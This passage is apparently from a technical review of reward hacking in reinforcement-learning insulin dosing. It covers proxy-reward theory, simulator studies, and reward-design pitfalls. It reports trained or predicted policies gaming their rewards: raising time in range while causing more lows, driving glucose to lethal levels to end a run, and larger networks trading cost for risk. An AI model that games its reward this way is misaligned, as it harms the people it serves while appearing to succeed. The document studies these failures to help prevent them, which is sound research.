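Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A single reversal makes a pair hackable, even if the loss is tiny and training is unlikely to find the reversal. The definition also counts excellent policies that score badly on the proxy, although training is unlikely to reach them. A training run that uses a hackable pair will therefore not necessarily go wrong.

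### Why training helps first and then hurts

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a policy trained on an imperfect proxy often improves by the true reward before it gets worse. The visit counts that policies can produce form a shape with flat faces and corners. Inside the shape, training can move straight in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and if the two rewards are at all similar, the true reward rises too. Once training reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

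Points inside the shape correspond to clumsy dosing, which a better policy can improve in every respect. At a face, reducing high glucose means accepting more low glucose. The next table follows an invented training run in which the proxy subtracts 3 points for each hour of low glucose and the true reward subtracts 5. Both subtract 1 point for each hour of high glucose.

| Stage | Hours high | Hours low | Proxy reward | True reward |
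|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 2 | −16 | −20 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.5 | −6.5 | −7.5 |
| End | 1 | 1.5 | −5.5 | −8.5 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true reward peaks in the middle.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, and found it in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards and environments, so it is not an estimate of the risk in insulin dosing.

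Their remedy is to stop training early. They treat each reward function as an arrow, ignore any part of it that cannot affect how policies rank, and measure the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's. An angle of zero means identical rankings. The designer supplies θ, the largest angle that the two rewards could plausibly have between them. Training stops when

gain in proxy reward ÷ distance moved in visit counts < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

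Beyond that point, at least one reward within the angle θ of the proxy would start to fall.

In the invented run, whose only two dimensions are hours high and hours low, the proxy's arrow is (−1, −3), with length 3.16. The true reward's arrow is (−1, −5), about 7° away, so the correct threshold is 0.39. Between the start and the middle, the proxy gains 1.8 points per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training continues. After the middle it would gain only 0.24, so training stops at the middle, where the true reward peaks.

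A designer who thought the angle was at most 3° would set the threshold at 0.17, and training would continue into the decline. A designer who allowed for 40° would set it at 2.0, and training would stop before the first improvement. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every decline when θ was correct, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

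Applying the rule to insulin requires the visit counts and θ, and both are hard to get. The state in Fox and colleagues' formulation contains 96 numbers, so researchers could only estimate the visit counts from simulated runs. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgement. The GRI's correlation of 0.95 with clinicians' rankings corresponds to an angle of 18°, since a correlation is the cosine of an angle. But that angle can't be used as θ, because the correlation describes ordinary care, whereas θ has to cover everything a policy could do, including doses no clinician would give.

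The kind of error in the proxy also matters. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case of over-optimisation in which the gap between proxy and goal is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A glucose score that is slightly wrong on most days and disastrously wrong on a few would have this kind of error.

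### Comparing with a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that, in practice, designers choose proxies with some familiar range of behaviour in mind. They call what produces this behaviour the base policy, or reference policy. In diabetes it could be the patient's current treatment. A reward function is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

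Under this definition, harmless reversals don't count as hacking and the threshold is clear, but it depends on the reference policy. If the patient's current treatment is the cautious policy in the first table, with a true reward of −8, switching to the aggressive one at −11 is hacking. If the current treatment scores −15, the same switch is an improvement, although the cautious policy would have been better.

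Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true reward a new policy gains:

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ ≥ (1/r) · ( [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

- π is the new policy and π₀ is the reference policy.
- R is the true reward and R̃ is the proxy.
- J(π, R) is the average reward per step that policy π earns under R, with later steps counting for less.
- σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards from step to step under the reference policy. Dividing by them puts both gains on a common scale.
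- r is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy.
- χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the reference policy's. For each combination of state and action, take the new policy's share of visits, divide by the reference policy's share and subtract 1. Then average over the new policy's visits.

If the two policies visit each situation equally often, χ² is 0. If the new policy visits half of the reference policy's usual situations twice as often and never visits the other half, χ² is 1.

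If the correlation r is 0.9, the proxy gain is one standard deviation and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least about 0.63 standard deviations, because (1 − √((1 − 0.9²) × 1)) / 0.9 ≈ 0.63. This is the largest increase the formula can guarantee at these values of r and χ², because a policy with a χ² of 1 cannot raise the proxy by more than one standard deviation.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a sharper limit of 0.9 for the same numbers. Both guarantees shrink as the new policy moves away from the reference. With the same proxy gain and correlation, both reach zero when χ² is about 5.3.

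The formula suggests training a policy to maximise the proxy minus a penalty that grows with χ², rather than the proxy alone. Laidlaw and colleagues show that keeping the right-hand side above zero rules out hacking. They also construct cases where some policy is better than the reference by both rewards, but no policy achieves a positive guarantee. The method can therefore leave a patient on mediocre treatment when a better one was possible.

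### What clinical expertise changes

The per-reading rewards implied by the GRI can serve as the proxy. Suppose the reference policy leaves a patient below 54 mg/dL 1% of the time, at 54–69 for 3%, at 181–250 for 20% and above 250 for 4%. The average proxy reward per reading is then −0.326, with a standard deviation of 0.62. A new policy that keeps every reading in range, and otherwise changes nothing, gains 0.52 standard deviations on the proxy, with a χ² of 0.39. If the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.9, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.28 standard deviations.

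The earlier policy that spends 5% of the day at 30 mg/dL and the rest in range also scores better than the reference on the proxy, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. If the reference policy produced such readings once in 10,000, χ² would be at least 25. The formula would then deduct 2.2 standard deviations, which exceeds the gain and leaves no guarantee. A training penalty based on χ² would strongly discourage this policy even though the GRI rewards it.

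Better clinical knowledge can let a policy move further from current treatment. If it raised the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99, the deduction for a given χ² would fall by two thirds. A proxy gain of one standard deviation would then guarantee some improvement up to a χ² of about 50, instead of 5.3.

But the correlation weights each situation by how often the reference policy produces it. Readings of 30 mg/dL that occur once in 10,000 barely affect it, so a reward can be badly wrong about them and still have a high r. The formula does not apply to situations the reference policy never produces. Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad without contradicting the assumed correlation.

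Clinicians know from physiology that an hour at 30 mg/dL is an emergency, even if they rarely see it happen, and a designer can write that into the reward. But the correlation cannot show whether the designer has thought of every such situation. Even for familiar situations, measuring r would require values of the true reward, and Liu and colleagues say that no principled method yet exists for choosing that reward.

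### Limited policies and capped doses

No real dosing algorithm can choose among all policies, because its network has a limited size, training stops at some point, and designers cap the dose. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking means limiting either the available policies or the optimisation, unless designers give up on maximising rewards.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes part of this reply precise. If the largest possible error in the proxy is known at each distance from a baseline policy, then the proxy cannot overrate a policy by more than the largest error at the furthest distance the policy is allowed to move. Limits that keep a policy closer to ordinary treatment therefore leave less room for gaming. Someone still has to measure these errors, which for insulin would mean learning how wrong the reward is in states that patients rarely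 enter.

Capping doses does not make a proxy unhackable. Below the cap, the policy can still adjust its doses in every direction, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem still applies. The cap reduces the damage a reversal can do, which probably matters more to a patient. However, a cap on each dose does not limit the combined effect of several doses or prevent the policy from giving too little insulin.

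Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related result about penalties for differences between a policy's choice and the reference policy's choice in the same state. For almost any such penalty, they can construct a case where the penalised proxy score improves but the true reward falls. Small differences accumulate, as in their glucose simulation, where slightly smaller doses led to glucose far outside the healthy range. Their χ² penalty avoids this because it also takes into account which states the policy reaches.

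One could also limit how far ahead a policy plans. Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward declined less when policies were short-sighted. Planning less far ahead also reduces the harm from a faulty simulator, which can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the reward is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how accurate a simulator must be to prevent reversals above a chosen size.

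With Fox and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most 100. A simulator could score one policy more than 1 point above another when it is actually more than 1 point worse. To rule out such reversals, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next can be off by only about 0.0001 in any state. A discount factor of 0.9 would allow errors about ten times larger for reversals of the same relative size. But a reward one hour ahead would then count for only 28% as much as an immediate one, and most of a dose's effect is still to come at that point.

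## Simulator experiments with hand-written rewards

Theory can show that a policy could game a reward, but not that training will produce such a policy. In a simulator, researchers can change the reward while keeping the virtual patient, meals and learning algorithm the same, and see how the trained policy's dosing changes.

### Changing only the reward

*Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested four reward functions on the simulator's average adult. Each trained policy adjusted basal insulin every five minutes and could also give glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. A standard calculator set the meal boluses. All four reward functions gave 1 point for a reading between 90 and 140 mg/dL and 0.1 for any other reading in the target range. The table shows how they scored readings outside the target range and the time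 in range each policy reached.

| Scheme | Below 30 mg/dL | 30 to 70 | 180 to 300 | Above 300 | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −1 | −1 | −10 | 75% |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 88% |
| 3 | −1 | −1 rising to −0.5 | −0.5 falling to −1 | −1 | 86% |
| 4 | −1 | −1 rising to −0.6 | −0.4 falling to −1 | −1 | 93% |

Scheme 2 capped every penalty at 1 point to make training more stable. It left the positive rewards unchanged, which altered the clinical trade-off. A reading of 60 mg/dL had previously cancelled out one reading between 90 and 140, but now cancelled out only half of one. Time in range rose by 13 percentage points, but the result does not separate the effect of steadier training from that of the new trade-off.

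Scheme 3 made the penalties grow with distance from the target range, and time in range fell by two points. Scheme 4 only adjusted the slopes, so that a reading of 60 received the same penalty as a reading of 240, rather than 210 as before. No reading's reward changed by more than 0.1, yet time in range rose by seven points. Zhu and colleagues give one figure per scheme and don't report the spread across repeated training runs, so chance may explain part of the rise. They also give no figures for low glucose under each scheme.

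The 93% is a tuning score from a single average patient. With scheme 4, Zhu and colleagues then trained policies for ten individual adults and tested each for 90 simulated days. Time in range averaged 85.6%, with 1.9% of the time below 70 mg/dL. Standard treatment, with a pump that stops when glucose is low, achieved 77.6% in range and 2.9% below 70 mg/dL.

*Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, a Norwegian study, compared nine rewards on one virtual patient in the Hovorka simulator. The policy again controlled only basal insulin. The study ran everything twice, first with one unit of bolus insulin per 30 grams of carbohydrate, then with one per 25 grams, which made the boluses 20% larger. It counted readings below 72 mg/dL as low. The table shows five of the rewards and the fixed treatment without learning. The risk index is the average of Kovatchev's danger score.

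| Reward | In range, smaller boluses | Low | Risk index | In range, larger boluses | Low | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed treatment) | 83.5% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 79.2% | 14.7% | 6.6 |
| 1 in range, 0 outside | 86.9% | 6.7% | 6.2 | 92.0% | 4.9% | 5.7 |
| Minus the squared distance from 108 mg/dL | 89.8% | 4.1% | 5.9 | 92.8% | 2.5% | 5.0 |
| Minus Kovatchev's risk | 86.6% | 3.8% | 5.5 | 91.5% | 1.6% | 4.3 |
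| Strict penalty for lows, none for highs | 83.6% | 0.0% | 4.8 | 86.9% | 0.2% | 4.1 |
| Minus the squared distance from a moving target | 89.0% | 0.0% | 4.6 | 91.0% | 0.1% | 4.1 |

With the smaller boluses, the reward of 1 for each reading in range increased time in range but nearly tripled low glucose, as the breakfast example predicted. If Kovatchev's index is the true reward, this is reward hacking, because the policy beat the fixed treatment on the proxy and did worse on the index. Whether a reward does harm depends partly on the treatment it replaces. With the larger boluses, the fixed treatment was already causing so many lows that the same reward improved both measures.

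The strict reward penalises readings below 90 mg/dL, subtracts 100 points for any reading below 54, and gives 0 for every reading above 180, so 181 and 400 mg/dL score the same. It eliminated lows with the smaller boluses but left glucose high 16.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% under the fixed treatment.

Of the nine rewards, the one with a moving target gave the best balance. It is the only one that scores how glucose returns to normal as well as its current level. When glucose is high, the target falls gradually, so the policy scores best by bringing glucose down at a set pace. A sudden drop lowers the score even if glucose ends up inside the range.

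The study concludes that rewards should contain more domain knowledge, such as stronger penalties for lows. Its results support this for low glucose, but they also show that training was incomplete. The policy trained to minimise Kovatchev's risk reached an index of 5.5, while the policy trained on the moving target reached 4.6 on that index. A fully trained policy would do at least about as well on its own objective as one trained on a different objective. The comparison therefore cannot separate how well each reward describes good treatment from how easy it is to learn from. The study reports spreads across 100 test days, not across repeated training runs.

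A Hungarian comparison, *Investigation of reward functions for controlling blood glucose level using reinforcement learning*, tested rewards on virtual patients with sensor noise and found "bump" functions the most efficient at achieving acceptable times in the glucose ranges. A bump function is a smooth hump that falls to zero at both edges and stays at zero beyond them. If a designer put the edges at 70 and 180 mg/dL, a standard version would give 1 point at 125, about 0.7 at 97 or 153, and 0 at both 69 and 30. The policy can learn from the slope inside the range which way to move glucose before it leaves, but the reward is flat outside the range and gives no direction there. The Norwegian study's Gaussian reward has nearly the same shape, and with the smaller boluses it left glucose low 6.2% of the time. The advantage of a bump may therefore depend on the algorithm and the patient.

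Training a policy for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation. In *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023) compared rewards with less computation, using the records of people who wore a commercial automated insulin system. They calculated each person's daily total under each reward and checked how closely the totals followed clinical measures. Magni's function and a triangular reward had the weakest correlations with time in range and time below range.

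But a high correlation did not guarantee good training. The reward of 1 in range and 0 outside matches time in range by construction, yet policies trained on it sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals. A fall from 300 to 250 mg/dL earns nothing, so the policy gets no signal that the change was an improvement. Beolet and colleagues used Zhu and colleagues' reward for their personalised policies.

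A low correlation is not strong evidence against Magni's function either. The people in these records spent about 30% of their time above range and only 1.3% below it, so the test provides little information about how a reward would score a policy that caused many more lows than the commercial system did.

### What designers use now

These comparisons did not produce a standard reward. *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier controllers trained with exponential, parabolic and "homeostatic" rewards, as well as the Magni and Kovatchev functions. Magni's function is the most common in the list. Policies trained on it reached 56% to 77% time in range, though the studies used different algorithms and test conditions.

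GUIDE itself uses a custom reward with many parts. Once an hour, it advises a person to inject a bolus, eat a snack or do nothing. Each person's own records train a model that predicts how their glucose will respond. The glucose part of the reward adds up a score for each of the next twelve predicted readings, g:

- below 70 mg/dL: −7 × (70 − g)
- from 70 to 180: 100 × (1 − |g − 125| / 55)
- above 180: −2 × (g − 180)

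The glucose score is 100 points at 125 mg/dL, 0 at either end of the range, and −140 at both 50 and 250 mg/dL. Five other parts of the reward score the advice itself, covering the timing of meals and injections, behaviour during sleep, stability, and repeated actions. For example, a rule may deduct points for eating too soon after the last meal.

Khamesian and colleagues put an upper and lower bound on the score from every behavioural rule, partly "to prevent reward exploitation". Without a bound, the score for time since the last injection could grow until it outweighed the score for the patient's glucose. The bounds are a sensible precaution, but the paper does not test what happens without them. Its table of parameters lists the rules' coefficients, which go up to 2,000, but not the bounds. An hour of perfect glucose earns 1,200 points, so a reader cannot check from the table that glucose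 always matters most.

The bounds do not apply to the glucose part, which has a separate weakness. A policy that held glucose at 155 mg/dL all day would earn about 13,100 points, while one that held it at 125 for 23 hours and at a dangerously low 50 for one hour would earn about 25,900. The large positive scores near 125 outweigh the penalty for the low many times over. Giving every in-range reading the same score would avoid this particular result but would also remove the slope that guides the policy.

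The trained policies did not behave like this. In simulations of 25 adults using the best policy, glucose was in range 85.5% of the time and low 0.5%. Those figures assume that people follow all the advice exactly. Khamesian and colleagues also used the same reward to train policies in five ways, and average time in range varied from 69% to 85%. That spread is nearly as wide as the one Zhu and colleagues found by changing the reward.

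### When ending the run pays

The loophole that Fox and colleagues closed with a 100,000-point deduction exists because their reward is the negative of Magni's risk, so it is never positive. Ten days of good control make 2,880 steps, which total −14,400 at an average risk of 5. If the policy instead gives a massive overdose and glucose reaches the lethal limit after 12 steps at an average risk of 150, the total is −1,800, so without the deduction the policy scores far better by killing the patient within an hour.

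Discounting makes good control score higher than the crash. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights of all future steps add up to about 100, so good control scores about −500. The crash happens almost at once, so its penalty keeps most of its weight and the score is about −1,704.

But a policy early in training may not have learned good control. Crashing still scores better than a constant risk above 17, which corresponds to holding glucose at about 250 mg/dL. The loophole is therefore most dangerous for policies that are still bad at dosing, because crashing can score better than anything else they have tried.

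The deduction removes this incentive. Twelve steps ahead, it is still about −90,000 after discounting, while even a reading held forever at 10 mg/dL, the edge of the lethal zone, would total only about −40,000. A crash a full day ahead lowers the total by about 5,500 points after discounting, more than ten times the total for good control.

Fox and colleagues used another fix when they adapted a trained policy to a new patient. They dropped the deduction, which had made returns less consistent, and added 100 to every reward. Good control then earns 95 points per step, or about 9,500 in total after discounting, while the crash earns about −570 and ends the run, so no later rewards are collected. The addition matters because a policy can shorten the run. If every run had the same length, all policies would gain the same amount and their ranking would not change. Steps still score below zero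 when glucose is under about 36 or over about 573 mg/dL, so ending the run would still score better for a patient already in such a state.

Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, combines the two fixes. The reward is 10 × (100 − Kovatchev's risk), except that any reading at or below 39 mg/dL receives −15,000. A reading of 40 still earns about 640 of a possible 1,000 points, so nearly all of the protection against severe lows depends on that threshold.

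Adding positive rewards does not always remove the incentive to end an episode early. Zhu and colleagues restarted the simulator when glucose went below 30 or above 300 mg/dL, and used a discount factor of 0.9. If glucose is at 290 and treatment would take two hours to return it to between 90 and 140, treating the patient scores about −3.8 in total under scheme 2. Letting glucose pass 300 scores −1, if the learner counts nothing after the restart. Under scheme 1, treating scores higher, at −8.4 compared with −10. In this calculation, the change that made training more stable also made leaving very high glucose untreated score higher than treating it. Zhu and colleagues do not report such behaviour, and their mealtime boluses did not depend on the policy.

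### How Fox and colleagues' policies performed

Fox and colleagues had also tried time in range and distance from a target as rewards, and chose Magni's function because it led to less hypoglycaemia. They compared the resulting policies with three conventional controllers. A PID controller sets the dose from the current distance to a glucose target, the distance accumulated over time and the rate of change. The basal-bolus controller imitates a person who counts carbohydrates and calculates each dose correctly. The third controller combines mealtime boluses with PID control. The table shows medians over ten-day test runs on all 30 virtual patients. The last column instead gives the share of runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL.

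| Controller | Meals announced | Risk | In range | Low | High | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | No | 8.86 | 71.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% | 0.12% |
| Learned policy | No | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 0.07% |
| Basal-bolus | Yes | 8.34 | 71.1% | 2.6% | 23.9% | 0.26% |
| PID with boluses | Yes | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.2% | 18.7% | 0.00% |
| Learned policy with boluses | Yes | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 0.00% |

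With announced meals, the learned policy had half the risk score of PID with boluses, but improved time in range by less than one percentage point. It mainly replaced low glucose with high glucose, which Magni's function rewards. The policy would probably also score better on the GRI. On that index, 3.2 fewer points of low glucose lower the score by at least 7.8, and 3.6 more points of high glucose raise it by at most 5.8, unless the existing high readings also got worse. GRADE weights high glucose more heavily, so it could reverse the ranking of the two controllers.

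According to the paper's abstract, total time in hypoglycaemia fell from 4,610 days to 6, but this does not fit the table. In a quarter of the test runs, the learned policy with boluses spent at least 0.9% of the time in hypoglycaemia. The test runs covered 90,000 simulated days in total, so that quarter alone accounts for about 200 days of hypoglycaemia.

The experiments also show that an average score protects poorly against rare disasters. Fox and colleagues saved a copy of each policy after every round of training. When they tested the final copy, almost half of the runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they chose the copy with the lowest average risk on ten days of validation data, nearly a fifth still did. They then excluded every copy that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL during validation, and chose the one with the lowest average risk from the rest. This check reduced failures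 to 0.07% without any change to the reward.

Short tests would have missed many of the remaining failures. Policies adapted from one patient to another failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs. None of these failures occurred in the first five test scenarios, which covered more than 12 simulated years. Three-day runs revealed only five failures.

### Penalising insulin

Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their reward could lead to excess insulin, because insulin costs nothing. Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, put a price on it. Their "zone reward" scores each step as follows:

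- 100–150 mg/dL: +10
- below 100 and not clearly rising: −1
- above 150 and rising: −1
- below 70 or above 200: −100, and the run ends

They then subtract 0.1 times the square of the dose, which can be any whole number of units from 0 to 5. They reason that large doses can build up insulin resistance, so that the body stops responding to small ones.

Because the penalty depends on the square of the dose, giving five units at once subtracts 2.5 points, while giving them as five separate one-unit doses subtracts only 0.5 in total. The reward therefore favours spreading insulin out, even after a meal, when an early large dose may be better. Someone who needs five times as much insulin as another person also incurs 25 times the penalty for each dose. These effects are weak in Basu and colleagues' formula, because a single reading in the target zone offsets the penalty for four of the largest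 doses. With a much larger penalty coefficient, a policy could score best by withholding insulin and leaving glucose high.

The reward penalizes a glucose reading of 201 as much as one of 69, although many people exceed 200 after a meal without immediate danger. Since runs start between 150 and 195, this penalty strongly favors policies that lower glucose quickly.

Basu and colleagues trained three kinds of policy on this reward. One used only the current glucose reading, so it had no information about insulin still active from earlier doses. It learned to give the smallest dose constantly, and the doses accumulated until glucose fell too low and the run ended. Basu and colleagues suggest the insulin penalty contributed to this behavior. The policy scored only slightly better than a simple fixed rule, so it was badly trained rather than gaming the reward.

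Of the other two policies, one received the history of its last 15 doses, and the other received a running total in which each past dose fades at a constant rate. The policy with the dose history often overdosed after meals and ended runs in hypoglycaemia, while the one with the running total gave small doses and never did so in ten evaluation runs. A clinician would have strongly preferred the second policy, but the two earned similar rewards. The reward did not guarantee the second policy's caution, which Basu and colleagues stress was an accident of training.

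All of these results come from one virtual adult, with sensor noise switched off. Fox and colleagues had found that this adult consistently had the highest rate of catastrophic failure in their experiments, so conclusions about the zone reward rest on a patient who is unusually hard to treat. Wang and Gu (2024) later reused both the modified simulator and the patient in *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

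### Exploits on paper and in trained policies

Designers predicted some of the problems above by examining a formula, while others occurred in trained policies. A predicted exploit may be too hard for training to find, and a harmful policy may have a cause other than its reward.

| Behaviour | Evidence | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Driving glucose to a lethal level to end the run | Predicted | Reward that is never positive |
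| Using too much insulin | Predicted | Reward that ignores the dose |
| Collecting points from behavioural rules | Predicted | Rules without bounds |
| Raising time in range while causing more lows | Seen in a trained policy | Reward that treats lows and highs alike |
| Giving constant small doses until glucose is too low | Seen in a trained policy | No information about earlier doses |
| Giving little insulin while glucose stays above 225 mg/dL | Seen in a trained policy | Simulator |

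In the last case, Beolet and colleagues suggest that an earlier policy held back insulin after meals because glucose in its simulator always returns to a steady level. In a real person, glucose might stay high.

Evidence for the lethal exploit is indirect. Fox and colleagues trained policies on six virtual patients with and without the 100,000-point deduction, and the deduction reduced catastrophic failures from 4.2% of runs to 0.2%. This is consistent with the exploit, but such a large penalty for extreme glucose would make almost any policy safer. If the policies trained without the deduction had fully learned to end runs early, nearly every run would have ended in catastrophic failure. Discounting may have kept them from using the exploit once they had learned to dose reasonably well.

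Only the rise in time in range that came with more lows clearly fits the definition of reward hacking. Finding so few cases is weak evidence that these rewards are hard to game, because researchers usually report a policy's time in range and time below range but seldom examine how it earned its reward. The studies also differ so much in patients, algorithms and length of training that a reward with no known exploit may have been tested less.

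### Designing rewards by trial and error

Like Zhu and colleagues, most designers develop their rewards by trial and error. They train a policy, look at the result and edit the formula. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. They then studied what can go wrong with this method.

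One study used a small grid world in which an agent must avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true reward is the number of steps without hunger, so it is known exactly, unlike in diabetes.

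Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of the reward and ranked the versions by how well the agents avoided hunger. The rankings depended heavily on the training settings. The correlation between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was only 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Changing the learning rate, which sets how strongly each experience alters the agent, gave a correlation of 0.11. One reward worked well with one algorithm and almost completely failed with another.

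A designer who keeps editing a reward until one algorithm performs well may be adapting it to that algorithm without describing the task any better. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, an hour to design a reward, choose an algorithm and train the best agent they could. Of these, 53% submitted rewards that did not encode the task in every layout of the grid, so even a perfectly trained agent would have behaved wrongly in some layouts. Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 68% had overfitted, which the study defines as having tried and rejected a reward that did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. That definition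 is fairly easy to meet, and one grid world cannot establish how common the problem is elsewhere.

The participants' comments help explain the faulty rewards. According to Booth and colleagues, 83% judged how good each state was by itself, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward was to drink forever and never eat, even though each number seems reasonable. Staying at the water earned a safe 0.3 at every step, whereas walking to the food risked thirst and its penalty.

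Clinicians who rate single glucose readings, as GRADE's panel did, make the same kind of judgement. GUIDE's scores also look sensible for single readings, and their faults appear only when a whole day's points are added up. A designer can catch many such faults before training by inventing a few days of glucose readings, including some bad days, and comparing their total scores.

Overfitting is harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues tuned their four schemes with one algorithm on one average patient. Fox and colleagues chose their discount factor together with the penalty for ending a run, so the two may work well only together. A reward from either study may produce worse treatment when used in another system.

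Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer* (2025), argue that reward design is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning in clinical care. They want researchers to benchmark and publish rewards, and to get credit for them as contributions in their own right. For insulin, a useful benchmark would train several algorithms on each reward, repeat the training from different random starts, and report low glucose and catastrophic failures separately from time in range. It would also need an agreed measure of success that does not come from the reward being tested, which Booth and colleagues could take for granted in their grid world.

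## Experiments with a deliberately mismatched reward

Researchers can measure the harm a mismatched reward does by writing two reward functions and deciding in advance which is the true one. They then train a policy on the other and score it on the true reward. Several papers have done this for insulin dosing using a clinical risk score and the cost of treatment, but they differ in which one counts as the true reward.

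### Lower risk at a higher price

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) investigated whether reward hacking gets worse as policies become more capable. They chose four simulated tasks (road traffic, pandemic lockdowns, an Atari game and insulin dosing) and built nine pairs of proxy and true rewards. For each pair, they trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxy. Depending on the task, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

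The dosing task used Fox and colleagues' version of the simulator. The proxy was a glycaemic risk score developed by medical researchers. The true reward was the expected treatment cost for a patient who cannot afford the lowest-risk option and would choose the cheapest. Insulin cost $0.32 a unit, and an emergency visit for hypoglycaemia cost $1,350, about the price of 4,200 units of insulin.

Larger networks lowered the patient's risk further than smaller ones did, but they also gave more insulin. The extra insulin cost more than the patient saved on emergency visits, so the larger networks scored better on the proxy and worse on the true reward.

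The true reward fell in five of the nine pairs, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the networks passed a certain size. In one traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all cars, while the true reward favored short average journey times. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway with little disruption. Larger ones stopped their car on the ramp permanently, which kept highway traffic fast but left the people on the ramp stuck.

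Insulin dosing was the only one of the five without such a jump. A gradual decline is easier to notice, but only if someone tracks the cost. A clinic that monitored only the risk score would have seen steady improvement.

### Misweighting, wrong quantities and narrow scope

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three types, which they illustrate with traffic. The same types occur in dosing.

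A *misweighted* proxy contains everything in the true reward but gets the relative importance wrong. For example, if a patient considers an hour of low glucose as bad as five hours of high glucose, a reward that penalises it only as much as three hours is misweighted.

An *ontological* misspecification uses different quantities to represent the same goal. For example, if a designer uses average glucose to represent good control, a day split evenly between 50 and 190 mg/dL averages 120, which looks excellent even though the patient's glucose was dangerously low for twelve hours. Pan and colleagues put their dosing task in this group because it uses risk to represent cost.

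A reward has a misspecified *scope* when it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. If a reward scored only the three hours after each meal, a policy could give oversized boluses without being penalized for the low blood glucose they cause in the fourth hour.

As the networks grew, the true reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the only one with too narrow a scope. In the Atari game, a misweighted proxy that had done no harm with larger networks did harm after longer training. Nine hand-picked pairs of proxy and true rewards cannot establish a general rate, but they suggest that what a glucose reward leaves out may matter more than the exact weights on highs and lows, which designers have focused on most.

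### The two formulas

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, reused both rewards to test a way of learning rewards from preferences, and printed them in full. With b as the latest glucose reading in mg/dL and u as the latest insulin dose, the rewards at each step are:

health = −10·(3.5506·((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932))² − 10u

cost = −0.32u − (10 × 1350) / (12 × 24 × 365), where the second term applies only if b is below 70

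The health formula treats any reading below 1 as 1 to keep the logarithm from going negative. Under both rewards, a step on which the patient dies scores −10¹³ instead.

The first part of the health reward is Magni's function, this time with the correct constants. The second part is a penalty for insulin, which is unexpected because Pan and colleagues describe their score only as a measure of glycaemic risk and cite Kovatchev for it. If doses are in units, each unit lowers the health reward by 10 points, as much as a single glucose reading of 216 mg/dL. Even the "health" reward therefore mildly favours using less insulin.

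In the cost reward, the fraction is about 12.8 cents per reading below 70. A year has 105,120 five-minute readings, so a patient who spent the whole year below 70 would be charged $13,500, the price of ten emergency visits. The charge is the same for a reading of 20 as for one of 69, and there is no charge for high glucose.

The table applies both formulas to three invented days.

| Day | Insulin | Glucose | Health reward | Cost reward |
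|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40 units | 140 mg/dL all day | −400 | −$12.80 |
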